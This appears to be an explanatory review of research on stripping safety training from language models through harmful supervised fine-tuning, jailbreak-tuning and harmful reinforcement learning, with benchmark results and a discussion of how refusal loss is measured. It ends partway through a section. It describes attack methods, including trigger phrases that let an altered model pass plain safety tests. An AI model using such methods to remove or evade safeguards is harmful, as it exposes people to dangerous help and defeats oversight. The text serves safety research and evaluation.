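# How removing safety training through fine-tuning affects reasoning and instruction-tuned language models

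## How models acquire refusals and how their loss is measured

Safety training teaches a large language model to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for committing a crime. Further training can undo it. Unalignment means altering a model so that it complies with requests it had learned to refuse, and anyone who can retrain the model can attempt it. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone retrains a model on harmless material. In both cases, researchers examine whether the altered model still refuses and whether it can still do anything well, because a model that answers every dangerous question with nonsense is of little use to a criminal even though it no longer refuses.

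### From raw text to refusals

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in large matrices. Software turns a text into numbers, passes them through the matrices layer by layer, and obtains a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything the model has learned, including refusals, is stored in the weights, and the model has no separate list of forbidden topics that a developer could lock.

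In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain its V3 model. The resulting base model already has most of the knowledge that later versions will show, including dangerous knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may well follow a question with a list of similar ones.

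Instruction tuning supplies the habit. The developer collects requests together with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, a procedure that goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective for a set of *m* examples as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

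$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where θ stands for the present weights, *u* for the user's request, *s* for any standing instructions from the operator, and *a* for the answer to imitate. Put plainly, training makes the given answers more probable after the given requests. The formula is indifferent to what the answers contain. If they are polite refusals of harmful requests, refusing becomes more likely, and if they are compliant answers to the same requests, complying does. Developers install refusals with the same tool that others later use to take them out.

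After imitation, safety training usually continues with answers that the model writes itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or label answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For its R1 model, DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

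Researchers can measure the effect of each stage when a model's developer publishes the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve of its 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, and the instruction-tuned version gave them to 3.0% after imitation. Preference optimization then raised the figure, and reinforcement learning brought it back only to 3.9%. Imitation therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement in this family, and the later stages, which aimed at other qualities, made the model slightly less safe even though the developer ran them itself.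 The base model's 39.0% may overstate its safety, because a base model that doesn't give an unsafe answer may simply have failed to answer.

### Two ways to make a reasoning model

An instruction-tuned model, in the narrow sense, answers directly. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens, and then answers. Developers produce reasoning models in two ways, which leave the models with very different amounts of safety training.

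One way is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with learning from human preferences: where a program can verify the outcome, as in mathematics or code, no reward model has to guess what people would like. DeepSeek's method has the model write a group of answers to each problem and scores every answer against the group's average:

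$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that one answer in a group of four is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, without showing the model how to reason. In its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to a base model, and the score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as the chains of thought grew longer. The reward covered only correctness and format, not safety. For the released R1, DeepSeek added imitation stages and a final round of reinforcement learning that included the safety reward model, which graded both the chain of thought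 and the answer.

Distillation is the cheaper way to train a reasoning model. The developer has a strong reasoning model, the teacher, write out many solutions, then trains a smaller student to imitate them. DeepSeek made six students from about 800,000 samples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. It used no reinforcement learning on the students because it wanted to show the effect of distillation by itself, so they skipped the stage in which R1 was trained with the safety reward model. Only the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, started from an instruction-tuned model. The other five started from models without instruction tuning, two of them specialised for mathematics. These five therefore had no refusals to lose, and could learn only those in the teacher's samples.

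Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found no documented safety training for the two distilled DeepSeek models they examined. They also examined Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which was distilled too and skipped its teacher's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had explicit safety training designed for reasoning models. gpt-oss-20b learned to recall written safety rules in its chain of thought and reason about them, first by imitation and then with rewards from a safety-aware judge. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that one distilled model did worse than its original on every safety test, and concluded that distilled models need safety training after distillation. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, gave the distilled DeepSeek models this training.

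The label "reasoning model" is therefore a poor guide to how much safety training a model has had. A distilled DeepSeek model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model differ in both training history and style of answering, so when an experiment compares them, a difference in refusals may come from either.

### Who can retrain a model, and by what means

Qi and colleagues describe two groups of people who can fine-tune a safety-trained model. The first group has the weights of an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published them. The second group consists of customers of a company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never sees its weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the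 only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through the data.

Someone who holds a model's weights can choose any training method and any reward, or edit the weights without training, as weight orthogonalization does. They can also switch off filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can centrally monitor the copies or recall them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

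A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the examples customers upload, monitor how they use the finished model, and shut it down. Experiments on such a service therefore test the company's checks and the durability of the refusals together. Experiments on open-weight models test only that durability, because the only safeguard is what the model learned in training.

The cost of retraining matters as well. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, and the computer must hold a gradient (the direction in which to adjust) and further bookkeeping values for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a layer's weight matrix *W* becomes

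$$W + BA$$

with *W* frozen and only *B* and *A* open to training. *B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. A pair of rank 8 that produces a correction of the same size has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the trainable part of a 9-billion-parameter model came to between 0.05% and 0.39% of the whole.

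*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that LoRA rests on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a simple change to the weights. This hypothesis holds better for some purposes than for others. In earlier comparisons collected in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA scored about two points below full fine-tuning on average across more than 100 tasks, with a wider gap in code and mathematics. In one of these comparisons, a larger adapter closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* also reports that LoRA tends to leave a model closer to its earlier behaviour. When used for unalignment, LoRA may therefore remove fewer refusals than full fine-tuning would, and may also do less damage to everything else. A study that uses LoRA and one that uses full fine-tuning can therefore reach different results and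 both be correct.

### Counting refusals and grading answers

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get an answer a grader counts as harmful. The grader may be a person, another language model or a simple program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help", and the choice makes an enormous difference. The StrongREJECT score, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, runs from 0 to 1 and grades how fully and usefully a reply serves the request:

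$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model grades each reply. It marks the reply as a refusal (1) or not (0), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The formula uses these ratings rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. A reply scores 0 if it is a refusal or if it gets the lowest rating on both scales.

Model A, an invented example, receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 20, answers 30 uselessly and answers 50 usefully. Each useful answer earns a 4 for specificity and a 4 for conviction, which rescale to 0.75 each, and each useless answer scores 0. The table compares A with two other invented models. B also refuses 20 requests, but all 80 of its answers score the same as A's useful ones. C refuses nothing and answers everything vaguely, earning a 2 for specificity and a 3 for conviction.

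| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, grader looks for refusal phrases | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, grader requires a score above 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Mean StrongREJECT score | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.375 |

Model A has lost most of its safety training as measured by its refusal rate. It is dangerous half the time by the stricter attack success rate, and its StrongREJECT score suggests even less harm. These figures are all correct, but the measures must be used together to distinguish A, B and C. The refusal rate does not distinguish A from B, although B is much more useful to an attacker. The mean StrongREJECT score does not distinguish A from C, although A still refuses a fifth of the requests and C refuses none.

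Studies also define "refusal" differently. Under the StrongREJECT instructions reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the grader marks a reply as a refusal if it offers no specific help, which would give A 50 refusals. *Olmo 3* reports a "refusal accuracy" equal to 100% minus the attack success rate. Under a strict grader, A would also score 50% on this measure, even though it declined only 20 requests.

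Measured success rates also depend heavily on how replies are graded. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, on three open-weight models. The average success rate was 68.3% when the grader searched for refusal phrases and 26.8% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate of the eight under the phrase search (96.0%) and the lowest under StrongREJECT (2.7%). Of 50 replies examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains much of the gap. StrongREJECT is also closer to human judgement. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the phrase search overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, compared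 with 0.01 for StrongREJECT.

Souly and colleagues explain the gap by separating willingness from capability. To isolate capability, they tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, so a jailbreak could not make it more compliant. The jailbreaks that worked best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same prompts also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. However, these results apply to contorted prompts, and a person who has retrained a model can ask in plain language. Dolphin itself often gave high-quality harmful answers when asked directly. Separate experiments are needed to show whether retraining lowers capability to a similar degree.

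The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, even if the model stays the same. Many studies count a request as a success if any of several replies meets the grader's criteria. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. The model scored zero when asked once, but over the repeated attempts half of the requests drew at least one harmful answer by the StrongREJECT criteria.

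For reasoning models, the safety score also depends on whether the grader reads the chain of thought. DeepSeek tested R1, without external filters, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The safety score was 58.0% with the chain of thought hidden and 35.0% with it included. Anyone who has a model's weights can read its chain of thought, so the lower score is arguably more relevant for open-weight models. Yamaguchi and colleagues graded only final answers.

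Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They wrote about prompts, but the conditions apply equally to fine-tuning. A 90% rate in one study and a 60% rate in another may reflect different requests, graders or numbers of attempts. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, with the same grader, is much more reliable.

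None of the three measures is enough to tell whether an altered model still performs well. Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT questions to which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, partly so that publishing replies would do no harm. A high StrongREJECT score therefore shows that a model gives specific and convincing answers to fairly easy questions, but it is weak evidence about hard ones. To measure the effect on harder tasks, researchers have to test the model on difficult harmless work, such as mathematics, code and science, before and after the alteration.

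## Supervised fine-tuning experiments, from single models to a 21-model benchmark

The most direct way to remove a model's refusals is to train it to imitate compliant answers to harmful requests. Researchers have done this since 2023 with models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and in each case most of the refusals disappeared. Other effects of the training are harder to establish, because the early experiments mainly counted harmful answers, and the largest one, from 2026, excluded any altered model that lost more than a tenth of its score on a difficult exam.

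### Why a few examples are enough

The imitation loss in supervised fine-tuning is the negative log-probability of the target answers. Since a model writes one token at a time, the loss for a single answer of *T* tokens is a sum:

$$-\log p(a \mid s, u) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid s, u, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

The lower the probability a model gives a target token, the larger that token's term in the loss. For example, a safety-trained model that nearly always opens its reply to a harmful request with an apology might give the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. Once that token is in place, the rest of the answer resembles text from pretraining, and the model might give each later token 60%, for a loss of 0.5. The gradient on the model's raw score for a target token has magnitude 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for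 the first token and 0.4 for each later one. The first token also shifts the model towards answering in every example, while the effects of later tokens vary between examples, because an answer about fraud and an answer about malware have few words in common.

The probabilities are invented, but they show why a few examples can be enough. The examples don't need to teach the model chemistry or programming, which it learned in pretraining. They only need to change a habit that safety training established across many topics, and the model uses the same weights for all of those topics. Qi and colleagues similarly inferred, from how little training it took to undo the habit, that safety training appeared to make only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. This could plausibly explain the results below, although none of the experiments tested it directly.

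### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They tested the models on 330 other requests, 30 for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5. Each model had the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the prompt can't account for the difference in harmfulness rate.

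Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2 was somewhat more resistant, reaching 50.0% with ten examples and 80.3% with fifty. A hundred examples produced no further increase. Harmfulness increased in all eleven categories for both models. In a separate experiment, ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained the models to put obedience first raised the rate from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. This is good evidence that the models learned a general willingness to comply rather than a set of harmful topics.

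| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Questions about images | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

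In the same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a model ten times larger was no harder to alter. Using LoRA, a single GPU and less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. The altered model did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability.

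All these models are now long out of date. By 2025, companies had tightened the checks on their fine-tuning services, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that the approach of Qi and colleagues no longer worked there. The results on Llama 2 did not depend on such checks because it is an open-weight model.

### Erosion by harmless data

The lower rows of the table cover fine-tuning that was not intended to remove safety training. Qi and colleagues trained the two models on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, making one pass through the data and using the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. Harmfulness rates rose in every case, by between 11.5 and 26.3 percentage points. The increase was much smaller than with harmful examples, but a company customising a chatbot for schools would not expect any increase.

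Fine-tuning weakened safety more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, and this pattern was consistent across both models and the datasets. Qi and colleagues suggested that developers may have covered these topics less thoroughly in safety training, or that the pretraining text was skewed. More aggressive training settings weakened safety further. More passes through the data did not reliably do so, probably because overfitted models also answer harmful requests poorly.

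They proposed two causes. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change to fit new material, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Alternatively, helpfulness and caution may be in tension, so that training only on helpful answers makes the model less cautious. If forgetting is the cause, any new material should weaken safety, whereas if the tension is the cause, requests paired with helpful answers should weaken it more than text that contains no requests.

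Later experiments give the second explanation some support. As a baseline for their attacks, Murphy and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on harmless material alone. They found only a limited effect, which barely varied with the training settings. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used passages from books, which contain no requests for a model to comply with. In an earlier version of that study, Qwen3-8B averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.34 after this training, and the different versions of Llama 3 8B averaged between 0.41 and 0.62.

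These scores look high for harmless data, and they are best read as an estimate of how bad an accident could get rather than of a typical one. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that made each model most harmful, which someone adapting a model in good faith would have no reason to do. The Llama range also includes a base model, which had no safety training to lose. Whether harmless solutions to mathematical problems have the same effect is a separate question, because training on them also changes the form of a model's answers.

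### Jailbreak-tuning

Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts. The attacker trains the model on harmful requests that contain a jailbreak, which makes the model especially susceptible to it. The attacker then adds the same kind of jailbreak to later requests.

Murphy and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, compared several kinds of prompt. One kind creates a conflict between being helpful and being cautious. Another uses a cipher or a language with few speakers, which safety training may not have covered. Others are harmless in themselves, such as an instruction about style or a trigger phrase unrelated to the request. They tested these prompts on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning, and used StrongREJECT to score the replies to 60 harmful requests.

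Plain harmful fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a score of around 0.35. Adding a style instruction to the training data raised the score to 0.7 or more, although the same instruction does nothing as a jailbreak on its own. Only prompts that set helpfulness against caution came close to the maximum on every model, typically scoring 0.8 or above. Adding a jailbreak prompt after plain harmful fine-tuning, rather than during it, produced only part of this effect, so the full effect requires training with the prompt. Newer models were not safer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

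How much jailbreak-tuning adds depends on how much harmful training the model gets. In a more detailed set of runs on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, all the methods produced similarly weak results with very light training and similarly strong results with heavy training. The prompts that appeal to helpfulness clearly outperformed the other methods only at intermediate amounts of training. The trigger phrase, which had made the attack more severe on several commercial models, gave no consistent advantage over plain harmful fine-tuning here. For someone who has the weights and can train for as long as they like, jailbreak-tuning therefore mainly reduces the amount of training needed, rather than adding a new ability.

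Nobody has fully explained why it works. FAR.AI's early hypothesis was that a fixed prompt concentrates the training on one weak point in the model's safety, instead of spreading it over many. Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts alone also tended to work better in fine-tuning, which fits this hypothesis, but there were few data points and many of the prompts had almost no effect by themselves. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the trigger phrases work, since random words are not an obvious weak point. Murphy and colleagues wrote in their full paper that they could not completely account for the effect.

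The trigger phrases also make a model harder to test. Qi and colleagues had already built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with a trigger added. Someone who tested it only with plain requests would have concluded its refusals were almost intact.

Murphy and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Three scored about the same after jailbreak-tuning as before. GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning, and jailbreak-tuning was never more damaging than plain harmful fine-tuning. Jailbreak prompts, by contrast, often make answers worse, as Souly and colleagues found. With the cipher and rare-language versions of jailbreak-tuning, however, the models refused little but answered poorly.

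The test has only 570 questions, so a difference of about three points can be due to chance. The instructions also asked the models to begin with the letter of their answer, so the test measured what they could recall immediately, not whether they could work through a problem. That is reasonable for models that answer directly, but it would miss a decline in step-by-step reasoning, the most important ability a reasoning model could lose.

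### FAR.AI's test of a distilled DeepSeek-R1

Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, FAR.AI had applied jailbreak-tuning to the model's 70-billion-parameter distilled version, a Llama model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Illusory Safety*, along with those for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 only with jailbreak prompts. They planned to fine-tune it too, but it is not among the models in their later paper. Headlines about the removal of R1's safety training therefore refer to the distilled model.

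The choice of student matters because this one, unlike DeepSeek's smaller students, had inherited refusals that fine-tuning could remove. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly every request, and none had a harmfulness score above 6%. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and rarely refused. FAR.AI also looked for requests that the distilled model would reliably refuse, and found none. Across more than 30 variants of the attack, the model answered even the request it refused most often seven times.

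One of these variants scored better in automatic grading than the version FAR.AI reported, with over 93% for harmfulness and a refusal rate of 1.7%. But when the researchers read its replies, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that its answers had become noticeably worse. For their main result, they chose a more capable version after checking that it usually gave detailed answers, "including some with reasoning", which implies that other answers had none.

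The experiment shows that fine-tuning can remove the refusals of a model trained to reason, but it is less clear that the model was still a reasoning model afterward. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific, convincing answers, which a model can often produce without a chain of thought. Scores on difficult mathematics before and after the attack would have settled this, but the published results don't include them.

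FAR.AI found no sign that reasoning models resist attacks better because they can think a request over, a possibility it had considered. When the models were tested with jailbreak prompts alone and their weights were unmodified, R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the others. But the four models in the fine-tuning test differed in size, developer, original safety training and the data used to attack them, and all scored above 80%, so it is hard to tell which was easiest to alter.

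### TamperBench: the same attacks on 21 models

Each of these teams chose its own models, training data and grader, and a model can look resistant just because the attacker picked settings that work poorly on it. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to remove some of these differences, and applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were base and post-trained versions from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families ("post-trained" covers everything a developer does after pretraining). The other five were versions of Llama 3 8B that various researchers had hardened against attack.

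Eight of the attacks retrain the model. Two train on harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. Two more use the same methods on harmful examples, and another uses harmful examples in French to test whether training in one language removes refusals in others. The other three are forms of jailbreak-tuning. The remaining attack does not change the weights, but searches for a string of numbers to feed into the model in place of words.

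For each model and each of the eight training attacks, a program tried 40 combinations of training settings, using earlier results to choose later combinations. This produced 6,720 altered models. The attack that does not change the weights required too much computation for a search, so it ran with one fixed configuration and may look weaker than it is.

Hossain and colleagues then discarded every altered model that had lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten possible answers to each question. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 59% could fall to about 53%. From the remaining models, they reported the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. This procedure closely imitates a determined attacker who wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. However, the reported score is the highest of many slightly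 noisy scores, so it tends to overstate what an attacker would get from a single attempt.

The limit made a large difference. Qwen3-8B scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before any attack. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the limit and chose the most harmful version, it scored 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Judged only by harmfulness, this would have been the most successful attack on the model, even though few of the attacked model's answers could be trusted.

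### Every model gave way

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74, regardless of the model's family or size and whether or not it had been hardened. A model would get that score if it refused about a quarter of the requests and answered the rest perfectly, or if it refused none and earned about 4 out of 5 for every answer. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack, which agrees with FAR.AI's results, but the two studies are not fully independent because two researchers worked on both.

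An earlier version of the study, which used less harmful data in some attacks and had a floor of 0.68, gives more detail on the methods. LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models. Its smaller change to the model was therefore not a disadvantage here, perhaps because a limit on lost ability favours a method that does less damage elsewhere. Harmful training in French was about as effective as the other openly harmful attacks, which again suggests that the model shares a habit across contexts.

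The main weakness of the design is that it uses a single exam to measure everything the model can do. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, and defended the choice by reporting that when an attack lowered a model's score on this exam by at least 10%, it also lowered scores on tests of conversation, following instructions, mathematics and coding by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. That shows that a fall on MMLU-Pro is a good warning of wider damage, but not that a model which keeps its MMLU-Pro score has kept its other abilities, and the limit relies on this second claim. In the earlier version, changes in MMLU-Pro scores tracked only weakly with changes in mathematics, the ability most worth checking in a reasoning model.

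Models of up to 8 billion parameters are also small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues have extended their experiments to models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but these runs are preliminary. The minimum of 0.74 applies only to the original 21 models. Larger models have lost their refusals in other experiments, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023 and the distilled R1 in 2025.

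A model's size probably has more effect on what it can do once its safeguards are removed than on whether someone can remove them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards, and tests their knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. The difference in usable dangerous ability between the two versions grew with model size, since a small model has little dangerous knowledge to give even when it stops refusing. The earlier TamperBench results show a milder version of this pattern. After attack, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.69 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.83. They refused about equally often, and the difference came mostly from the quality of their answers.

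### Why Qwen3 and Llama 3 went in opposite directions

TamperBench includes both the base and the post-trained version of most models. A base model has had little or no training in refusal, so a post-trained model that ends up as harmful as its base version after the same attacks has kept no protection from its safety training. If it ends up less harmful, some of that protection may have survived.

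In the two main families, post-trained Qwen3 models ended slightly less harmful than their base versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models ended slightly more harmful. The earlier version of the study reports the scores by size, averaged over the malicious attacks. A small model trained to grade replies by the StrongREJECT criteria produced the scores in this table.

| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
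|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.77 |

With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the post-trained Qwen3-8B again scored lower than its base version (0.74 against 0.83), and the corresponding Llama 3 model again scored higher than its base version (0.77 against 0.70). The post-trained Qwen3-8B therefore looks about as resistant as the post-trained Llama with this grader, but far more resistant with the other (0.57 against 0.77). In the worst case across all attacks, the two scored almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.88.

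The parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the split. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3-8B refused 19% of requests, compared with 12% for its base version, and its answers were slightly less specific and convincing. Most of the gap at this size comes from the refusals. The base and instruction-tuned Llama models differed less in how often they refused. Instruction tuning had made the Llama models better at answering, and the attacks left that skill in place, so their harmful answers were better too. This is clearest in the 1-billion-parameter model, whose answers scored 4.35 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.90 for the base version. At 8 billion parameters, better answers and slightly fewer refusals contributed about equally to the gap.

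These results don't establish that reasoning models retain their refusals better, because Hossain and colleagues do not report whether Qwen3's thinking mode was on. By default, Qwen3's post-trained models write a chain of thought before answering, while the Llama 3 models answer directly. The search chose among three generic prompt formats, and nothing indicates that the models reasoned at length in any of them. If the harmful training examples contained no reasoning before the answer, as is usually the case, fine-tuning would also have pushed the models to skip their reasoning.

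A small manual check in the earlier version gives another reason for caution. The researchers read ten replies from the post-trained Qwen3-4B before any attack. Five were refusals and five were incoherent, for example repeating the same string over and over. A model of this quality doesn't normally break down on half of its requests, so the layout may have disrupted it. After a LoRA attack, it answered seven of the ten requests, refused two and was incoherent once, whereas the attacked base version answered all ten. Some of Qwen3's apparent resistance may therefore come from a mismatch between the model and the test, in addition to whatever its safety training contributed, but ten replies are too few to show how much.

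FAR.AI's runs on Qwen3-8B don't fill the gap, because Murphy and colleagues turned thinking mode off in both training and testing to match their other models. Giving the same model the same harmful training with thinking mode on, then testing it on hard problems as well as harmful requests, would allow a much better comparison than Qwen3 against Llama.

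## Reinforcement learning experiments

In harmful reinforcement learning, the model answers harmful requests and a grader rewards the answers that comply. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this doesn't require harmful example answers for the model to imitate. Researchers in China and at Microsoft showed in 2025 and 2026 that this method can remove most refusals from models of up to 20 billion parameters, including reasoning models. The Chinese team also trained one model with its chain of thought on and with it off, a comparison that the supervised experiments did not include.

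### From a grader's scores to new weights

The quantity that training tries to raise is the average score of the model's own answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is an answer to it from the model with weights θ, and *r* is the grader's score. Harmful reinforcement learning uses the same formula as safety training, except that *r* is high when the model complies with a harmful request rather than when it refuses.

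Both teams used the group-relative method that DeepSeek used for R1, in which an answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the rest of its group. The four scores below, for answers to one harmful request, are invented and have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.37.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0 | −0.4 | −1.07 |
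| Refusal with some general background | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.53 |
| Vague, partial answer | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 1.0 | +0.6 | +1.60 |

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, write the training loss in a simplified form that shows how close it is to imitation. For a group of *G* answers it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \cdot \left(-\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log p\,(y_i \mid x)\right)$$

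The part in brackets is the supervised loss from the previous section, averaged over the answer's tokens. The full answer therefore acts like a supervised example with a weight of 1.60. The refusals have negative weights, so training makes them less probable, and the vague answer has no effect.

If all four answers were plain refusals, they would all score 0, and training would have no basis for favoring one over another. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes complying, at least partly. Such answers are probably not hard to get, since even Llama 2 gave some when Nguyen and colleagues repeated their requests often enough.

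### Why a model's own answers may change it less

An answer written by someone else may be one that the model would almost never produce, and imitating it can require a large change. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after training:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = \sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

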